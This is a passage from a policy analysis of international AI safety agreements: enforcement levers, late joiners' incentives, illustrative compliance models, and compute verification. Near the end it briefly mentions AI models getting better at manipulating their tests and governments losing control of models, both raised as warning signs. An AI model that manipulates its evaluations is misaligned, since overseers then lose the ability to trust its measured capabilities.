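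The threat is also much less believable against a state with nuclear weapons. The draft deals with this by making the two strongest AI powers its founders, but Russia, India and Pakistan could still be outside. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but add that precedents show such measures are feasible, not that they work.

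### Would fear be enough?

These levers would matter less if governments were frightened enough of AI to limit it anyway. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to sign once they understand the risks. China has shown some signs of taking the risks seriously. Belfield reported in 2024 that it had committed to setting up an AI safety institute in a document from a Communist Party leadership meeting. A draft for a Chinese AI law also tied scrutiny of a model to the computing power used to train it.

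These steps make it harder to argue that Beijing regards AI safety as a Western trick, but they do not show that China would stop first. Suppose a government thinks that training its next model carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that its rival will train a similar model with a separate 5 per cent risk. The total risk is about 9.8 per cent. If the government stops alone, the risk falls only to 5 per cent, and the rival gets whatever advantage the new model brings. A frightened government could reasonably continue and try to be more careful than its rival.

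Fear of superintelligence does the most to bring states into an agreement when it makes two rivals want the same terms and each can check that the other has stopped development. Without both conditions, fear can speed up a race, because a government that believes superintelligence is possible will dread a rival building it first.

China's conduct is mixed. Capelouto reports that in July 2026 Xi told an audience in Shanghai that countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source". Anyone can download an open-source model and remove its safeguards, so a government worried mainly about losing control would probably be more hesitant to promote such models.

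### How good are the outsiders' alternatives?

Refusing to share a model does little harm to a country that can get one nearly as good elsewhere. The most important alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work so that others can run and modify it on their own computers. Axios reported in June 2026 that Chinese AI was closing the capability gap with American models, and that Chinese models could change the global balance without beating those of OpenAI or Anthropic, as long as they are useful, available and widely adopted.

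Chinese models are also much cheaper. Emily Weinstein, who works for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said on a panel at the Center for a New American Security that China can often supply the infrastructure to go with them, free or for much less. At the UN's meetings in Geneva in July 2026, Chinese officials and executives promoted open models to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere.

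Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads Tanzania's technology commission, told Capelouto that "America leads the pack", although Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network. Mwasaga is developing a national system on which local companies can use American or Chinese models. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM computer. Some officials worry that Chinese models reflect Beijing's views on matters such as Taiwan. Outsiders can benefit from this competition without fully trusting China, because simply having the choice strengthens their position with Washington.

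The cost-benefit model shows how much a good alternative weakens a penalty. In the earlier example, a penalty of 2 on outsiders lowered the outside value from 3 to 1, which was enough to make a heavily burdened member, receiving 4 per period, comply. Now suppose that a substitute makes up three quarters of what the penalty takes away. The outside value is then 2.5, and the largest temptation the state resists is

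0.5 × 9 × (4 − 2.5) = 6.75.

Cheating is worth 8, so the state cheats again. It still joins, because membership is worth 35 and staying out is worth only 25. With these numbers, the penalty stops deterring cheating once substitutes replace more than about three fifths of the loss. The same reasoning applies whether the founders withhold models, chips or markets, because the state loses only what it cannot replace.

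Even if China joined an agreement and stopped publishing new models, nobody could recall the ones people have already downloaded. These normally lose value quickly as better ones appear. An agreement that halted progress at the frontier would slow that decline, because a model a few months behind would fall no further behind while the halt lasted. Hoarded chips would also keep their value longer, so a stricter agreement would let outsiders rely for longer on what they already had.

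### Three kinds of outside state

Outside states differ too much for one offer to suit them all. A rival frontier power, such as China or the United States, can train leading models itself. A middle power cannot match those two but has something they need, such as chip-making equipment, money or a large market. Many other countries only use AI built elsewhere.

| Lever | Who holds it | Rival frontier power | Middle power | State that only uses AI |
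|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | United States and four other suppliers | Slows it, but it builds its own | Strong if it buys in bulk | Modest, since it can rent computing |
| Market access | Governments with large markets | Some effect on its exporters | Strong if it exports AI products | Weak |
| Models, computing and aid | Mainly the United States and China | Weak | Useful, especially with a vote | Strong |
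| Sanctions and force | United States and China together | Hardly believable | Believable but resented | Rarely needed |
| Fear of AI | Nobody | Strong if both rivals share it | Helpful | Helpful, but it has little to give up |

A rival power needs proof that the other side is also holding back, and it will want to help write the rules. Lifting chip controls could be part of a deal with China, but tightening them seems more likely to speed up China's own chip industry than to bring it into an agreement. If the United States is the outsider, as with the Paris Call, no foreign government could make a comparable threat.

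Middle powers can be harder to win over than their size suggests, because both sides want them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that his country wants "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can preserve some technological independence. They are likely to ask for a vote as well as access. Founders would be wise to grant both early, since a group of middle powers with its own computing centres would have much less reason to join later.

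A country that only uses AI gives up very little by accepting a cap on AI training. Cheap computing, training for officials and a monitoring service might be enough to persuade it, although WAICO offers some of this without asking for any limits in return. Founders should not ignore such countries, because a developer that wanted to escape the rules could build a data centre in one of them. Belfield warns of "compute havens" that would work like tax havens. Founders would need to offer a country much less before that data centre exists than after its government has come to depend on the revenue.

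### Starting without the United States or China

Scher and colleagues conclude that an effective agreement needs both the United States and China, as do Scholefield and colleagues. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor might take a couple of years to reach the same point. By this logic, a halt by the Paris governments alone would gain almost no time, because their developers are not in the lead. They would take the losses from halting while the most dangerous work continued elsewhere, and their own companies might move abroad.

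Trager and colleagues nevertheless recommend that smaller groups begin while broader talks continue. A small group can agree sooner, and its members then have an alternative if the broader talks fail, which can make a larger group more willing to compromise. Two of the Paris signatories, the Netherlands and Japan, host companies that the chip industry cannot do without. The two governments could in theory attach safety conditions to what these companies supply, but both rely on the United States for their defence, and it is difficult to imagine either using this threat against Washington.

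The case for starting is much better for common tests, incident reports and licences for large data centres than for a cap on training. The first three are useful even with nine members, and the United States or China could adopt them later without admitting defeat. A cap is useful only if it covers the leading developers. The Paris governments could still draft one now, to take effect only when both powers accept it, as Gilligan's model treaty takes effect only when every invited state has signed. They would lose nothing in the meantime, and a text would be ready if a serious accident suddenly made Washington and Beijing want one.

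## Which terms would lead late joiners to defect from an AI safety agreement?

The AI arrangements of December 2026 require so little that few members would be tempted to cheat. A ceiling on training would require much more, and a state that joined late might find that the terms suited only the founders. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what such terms could look like, because it specifies who decides what.

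The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for smaller runs above 10²². The United States and China can change these limits if both agree, while other members can only make recommendations. Members have no right to use one another's models.

Other parts of the draft are fairer. Inspectors also check American and Chinese training runs, and the two powers pay the regular budget. A country that joins in the third year signs the same text as one that joined on the first day. But the ceiling doesn't cover models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above it in mid-2025, and people could go on using them. Anyone can download many of these, but companies keep the others private. A late joiner without such a model would have to accept a ceiling its competitors had already passed.

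### One-off and lasting burdens

The table lists terms that founders might plausibly impose, some of them harsher than anything in the draft.

| Term | Burden | Likely effect on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling below the founders' best models | Lasting | Weakens it, since the joiner has more to gain by cheating |
| Founders' older models or chips exempt | Lasts until they are obsolete | Weakens it for the same reason |
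| Inspection of late joiners only | Lasting | Mixed, since it catches more cheats but costs the joiner more |
| No vote on thresholds | Lasting | Weakens it, since the joiner can't stop its terms getting worse |
| Special reviews with no end date | Lasting | Weakens it slightly |
| Registering chips and moving them to monitored sites | Mostly one-off | Strengthens it, since less hardware is left to cheat with |

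Inspection is the hardest of these terms to judge. Under the original terms of the earlier model, the limit on the temptation a member will resist is 13.5. Suppose that special inspections raise the chance of expelling a cheat from 0.5 to 0.8, but also raise the yearly cost of complying from 4 to 5. The limit then rises to 0.8 × 9 × 2 = 14.4. If more intrusive inspections raise the cost to 5.5, the limit falls to 10.8. Founders could therefore inspect a joiner so heavily that it became more likely to cheat, even though they would catch it more often.

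A state without a vote also has to worry about future rules. One compromise is to reserve some seats for the leading powers and elect the rest. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 of the 35 seats on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the whole membership elects the other 22. A late joiner could at least hope to win an elected seat.

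A ceiling that preserves other states' lead can give a member a reason to leave. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. Japan was a founder that had helped negotiate the treaty, but its navy resented the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan was by then at odds with the other powers over its conquest of Manchuria, so the ratio was not its only reason to leave.

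A fixed AI ceiling would invite similar resentment. In May 2026, during talks with China about AI safeguards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A 2026 column in Jewish World Review argues that Chinese officials already accept that the risks are serious, but need persuading that AI safety isn't another name for holding China back. A ceiling just below the best American models would make them much harder to persuade.

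### A state that joins three years late

Suppose the founders set a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations per training run when their best model has already taken 10²⁶, and another state joins three years later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a run at the ceiling would achieve as much as one 27 times larger did at the start, so the joiner could legally match a model that had taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations then, about a quarter of what the founders' best model took. About 14 months later, a new run at the ceiling would match the founders' model.

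But the draft also bans most research into better algorithms, because it would undermine the ceiling. If the ban works, the joiner can never legally catch up, so a more effective agreement preserves the founders' lead for longer.

An effective agreement also makes cheating more profitable. Suppose an illegal model is worth 3 to the joiner in its first year, and a payoff next year counts for 0.9 of the same payoff today. In a fast-moving field, where the model loses half its value each year, it is worth 3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 5.5 in total. If the agreement has stopped everyone else, the model might lose only a tenth of its value each year, which would make it worth 3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 15.8.

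The founders could make the joiner one of three offers:

- **A bare ceiling.** The state accepts the ceiling with no vote and no access to the founders' models.
- **A ceiling with access.** The state accepts the same ceiling but can use the founders' models and vote on thresholds.
- **A temporary exemption.** The state may train models as large as the founders' best for three years, under inspection, and must then keep to the ceiling.

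As before, the numbers are invented. Membership is worth 10 a year, staying out is worth 3, joining subtracts 5 once, and the chance of expulsion is 0.5. The ceiling subtracts 6 a year if the state has no model like the founders', and 4 if it has one or can use theirs. In the second case, an illegal model adds less, say 1 in its first year, or about 5.3 in total.

| Offer | Yearly cost | Value of joining | Gain from cheating | Largest temptation resisted | Result |
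|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare ceiling | 6 | 35 | 15.8 | 4.5 | Joins and cheats |
| Ceiling with access and a vote | 4 | 55 | 5.3 | 13.5 | Joins and complies |
| Exemption, state catches up | 4 | 55 | 5.3 | 13.5 | Joins and complies |
| Exemption, state fails to catch up | 4, then 6 | 40 | 15.8 | 4.5 once it ends | Joins, then cheats |

Staying out is worth 30, so the state accepts every offer. Under the bare ceiling, it would then cheat even if the members caught and expelled every cheat, because an illegal model is worth 15.8 and the threat of expulsion deters it only from gains of up to 9. With access and a vote, it complies as long as the chance of expulsion is at least about 0.2, so in this example good terms can make up for quite weak verification.

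If the founders withdrew the access, much as Washington suddenly restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the state would again be subject to the ceiling without the access, which would give it a reason to cheat. The vote matters mainly because it protects the state against such a withdrawal, so it would have to cover access as well as thresholds.

Iran's experience is a warning about such promises. In 2015 it accepted special limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. In 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran kept to the limits at first, then broke them step by step as the sanctions tightened.

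A temporary exemption lets the state train its own model, so the state doesn't rely on the founders' goodwill in this way. But the exemption permits more of the training runs that the agreement exists to prevent. It also fails if the state cannot get enough chips in time. When the exemption ends, the state will probably ask for an extension, and it may start cheating if the founders refuse. It might also stretch the exemption to cover new projects, as China did with its grandfathered reactors, so the founders would need a closed list of permitted runs.

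### What inspectors can find

Two studies from 2025 were fairly optimistic about verifying AI agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) judged that many agreements could probably be verified, even if governments needed this very soon, given political will and some help from the countries under inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggested borrowing methods from nuclear inspectors, such as cameras that reveal tampering. Inspectors could also compare a data centre with its building plans to check for hidden rooms full of chips.

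The latest assessment, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), adds estimates of what inspectors could miss. It divides the work into three tasks: watching known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two to remain manageable, because an inspector can cut the power to a known site and so few factories make advanced chips that monitors could follow each chip from the production line. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the sites that hold them get smaller.

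A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts. Its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building, so satellites can usually spot the site. One program for finding data centres in satellite images identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four sites below that. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

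These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Sales records help limit how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

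A hidden site doesn't have to be very large. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so 1,000 would take about 12 days. With the old algorithms, those 1,000 chips would need more than three years to match the founders' best model in the example, but if algorithms had improved 27-fold, they would need about six weeks. A real project would take longer, since it would also need data, staff and some failed attempts. Still, by keeping hidden projects slow, the ban on algorithm research may help verification as much as satellites do.

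If members track every new chip, they need to search a state for hidden chips only when it joins. But the later a state joins, the more unregistered chips it could have bought and hidden, unless the founders refused to sell to it.

People may notice violations that satellites miss. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty that had no inspectors, and defectors revealed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would still be useful if a developer spread its training over many small sites.

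### What expulsion cannot take back

Detection deters cheating only if violations have consequences, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what those should be. In the older regimes, members could often undo part of a violator's gain by cutting off fuel to a reactor or putting tariffs on the exports of a country that broke trade rules. But a trained model is a file, so a government could copy it to another country before inspectors arrived, and its researchers would still remember how they made it.

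The proposals therefore concentrate on hardware. Under the draft treaty from the institute MIRI, a state that leaves must spend 12 months helping to disable its large groups of chips. Losing those chips would make it harder for a state that cheated to train its next model, but the state would still have the model it had already trained and could run it on far fewer chips than it needed for training.

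Because cheating can be fast, inspectors would also have to act quickly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can arrive 12 hours after giving notice, and the state cannot refuse them. MIRI proposes inspections within 24 hours when there is good reason for concern. Either deadline would be short enough to interrupt a 12-day training run, but only if someone had already reported a suspicion.

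AI is easier in one respect than trade or missile exports, because a state that cheats may harm itself. A company that illegally exports missile parts is in no danger from them, whereas a government that secretly trains a dangerous model could lose control of it at home. Suppose the late joiner would lose 200 in such an accident, on the scale used above. If its leaders put the risk from an illegal run at 6 per cent, the expected gain from cheating falls by 12, from 15.8 to 3.8, and the state complies even under the bare ceiling. If they put the risk at 3 per cent, the expected gain is 9.8 and the state cheats.

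Sharing evidence about accidents with late joiners could therefore improve their compliance as much as inspections would. But a government that suspects the founders of protecting their lead will discount the evidence they share. It would be more likely to believe tests that its own scientists had helped to run.

### The agreement may change faster than a state can join it

The WTO's late joiners took an average of 10.5 years to join. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year for that long, a training run at the original compute ceiling would achieve as much as a run about 100,000 times larger could have at the start. The trend can't be relied on to last that long, but circumstances could change during even a short negotiation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Two years of talks about how to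 treat that lead would be more than three times as long as the lead itself.

A fixed ceiling gradually permits more capable models. To keep the permitted capability constant, the members would have to cut the ceiling by two thirds every year, to about 3.7 × 10²² operations after three years. That would be safer but much harder on a late joiner, which would face a limit 27 times lower than the one the founders first accepted, while the founders kept their old models.

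The draft treaty provides for a review conference only every three years. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it. This process is quick enough for safety, but a late joiner could sign under one ceiling and face another within weeks. Founders could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a schedule or formula for future changes. They could also keep their older models under joint supervision, so that a stricter ceiling would burden them too.

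### Better ways in and out

Provisional adherence could shorten the wait. A government would promise in a letter to follow the rules and register its chips at once, then negotiate full membership while receiving incident warnings and some computing time. It would no longer have years in which to buy chips unobserved. But the founders might leave the state in this position indefinitely, bound by the rules without a vote, as the missile exporters did with China. A deadline would help. For example, the state could become a full member automatically if the members hadn't decided within a year.

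Open signature, which the Paris Call uses, is faster still, because no member can delay a state's entry to extract a concession or settle an unrelated quarrel. However, it also prevents the founders from screening out states that plan to cheat. That matters little when members only promise to share test results, but if the agreement gives them access to powerful models, founders would want a state to register its chips and admit inspectors before it received anything valuable.

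Special terms for late joiners can stay in force for a time without becoming a permanent burden if they have an end date. The agreement should state what replaces each term when it expires, which China's WTO protocol failed to do for dumping, and expiry shouldn't depend on a later vote by the founders. For instance, extra inspections for late joiners could end after two years without violations, leaving only the inspections that everyone else accepts. China's permanent trade obligations offered no such reward for good conduct.

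An end date for the whole agreement is riskier. Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state that joined in the third year would wait only two years for a chance to renegotiate. But Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to end could use the remaining time to prepare to speed up development once they do.

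In the model, a member also has more reason to cheat if it expects the agreement to end, because it then has less to lose from expulsion. With one year left after the current one, the largest temptation it resists under the access offer falls from 13.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35. An illegal AI model would be worth at least 1.8 to it over those two years, so it cheats. Founders would do better to put end dates on the unequal terms and lead members to expect that the agreement itself will be renewed.

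Finke would also let a state withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, which took about that long. If an outside state began building one, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Where no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. The draft treaty's 12-month notice period gives the other members more time to react, but makes joining a bigger commitment for a government unsure about the risks.

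Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs. A government that can leave legally has less reason to cheat in secret, and the other members learn of its decision. Legal exit can still do lasting harm. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon three years later, and has kept its arsenal despite sanctions. Four months could be enough to train an AI model that no later penalty would remove.

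### Do generous terms reward delay?

If late joiners get access, votes and exemptions, other states may decide to wait for the same treatment. China and India benefited from waiting to join the Montreal Protocol, because by then its founders had created a fund for developing countries. Delay is more dangerous with AI, because a state can use the time to train larger models and then demand that the agreement allow them.

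Waiting is attractive when a state expects better terms later. Suppose a state is offered the bare ceiling now, worth 35, but expects an offer with access next year. Waiting gives it 3 this year and 0.9 × 55 = 49.5 after that, a total of 52.5, so it waits. If the founders offer access now, joining at once is worth 55 and waiting gains nothing. Founders who start with harsh terms and soften them when states refuse therefore lead other states to expect the same and hold out.

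The objection is stronger against exemptions than against access or votes. An exemption based on what a state has built by the day it joins rewards it for building more beforehand. Founders could instead base exemptions on what each state owned on a fixed date, but that would preserve the lead that late joiners resent. Access to existing models avoids this dilemma because a state gets no more of it by delaying. Founders could also reserve the first seats on the threshold-setting body for states that join in the first year, provided that later members can win seats too.

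MIRI proposes another way to make late entry easier. The large founding economies would pay for monitoring at the beginning, when it costs most because few members have to watch many outsiders. Small countries could then join once the cost has fallen. This encourages small countries to wait, but most have no frontier developers, so their delay would do little harm.

### Can a pact work without trust?

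Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once chaired the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, thinks the United States and China can limit AI without trusting each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that neither government gains from losing control of its own systems, so they need to agree only on what would be catastrophic. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and argues for making cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that keeping the agreement is the sensible choice.

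The model partly supports this. It has no term for trust, and a state complies if it has enough to lose and a high enough chance of losing it by defecting. But a late joiner must also believe that the founders are keeping the rules and will deliver the benefits they promised, and it cannot check if only joiners are inspected. An agreement that doesn't rely on trust must therefore let joiners inspect founders too, which the founders of an unequal agreement might be least willing to accept.

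Wagman would also replace a general speed limit with agreed warning signs. Developers would slow down or pause if, for example, AI began to do a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models became better at manipulating their tests. This would be fairer to late joiners than a fixed limit, because the leading developers would usually be the first to reach the warning signs and have to slow down. But most of these signs appear only inside a company, where satellites can't detect them, so a founding state could hide one much more easily than a large data centre.
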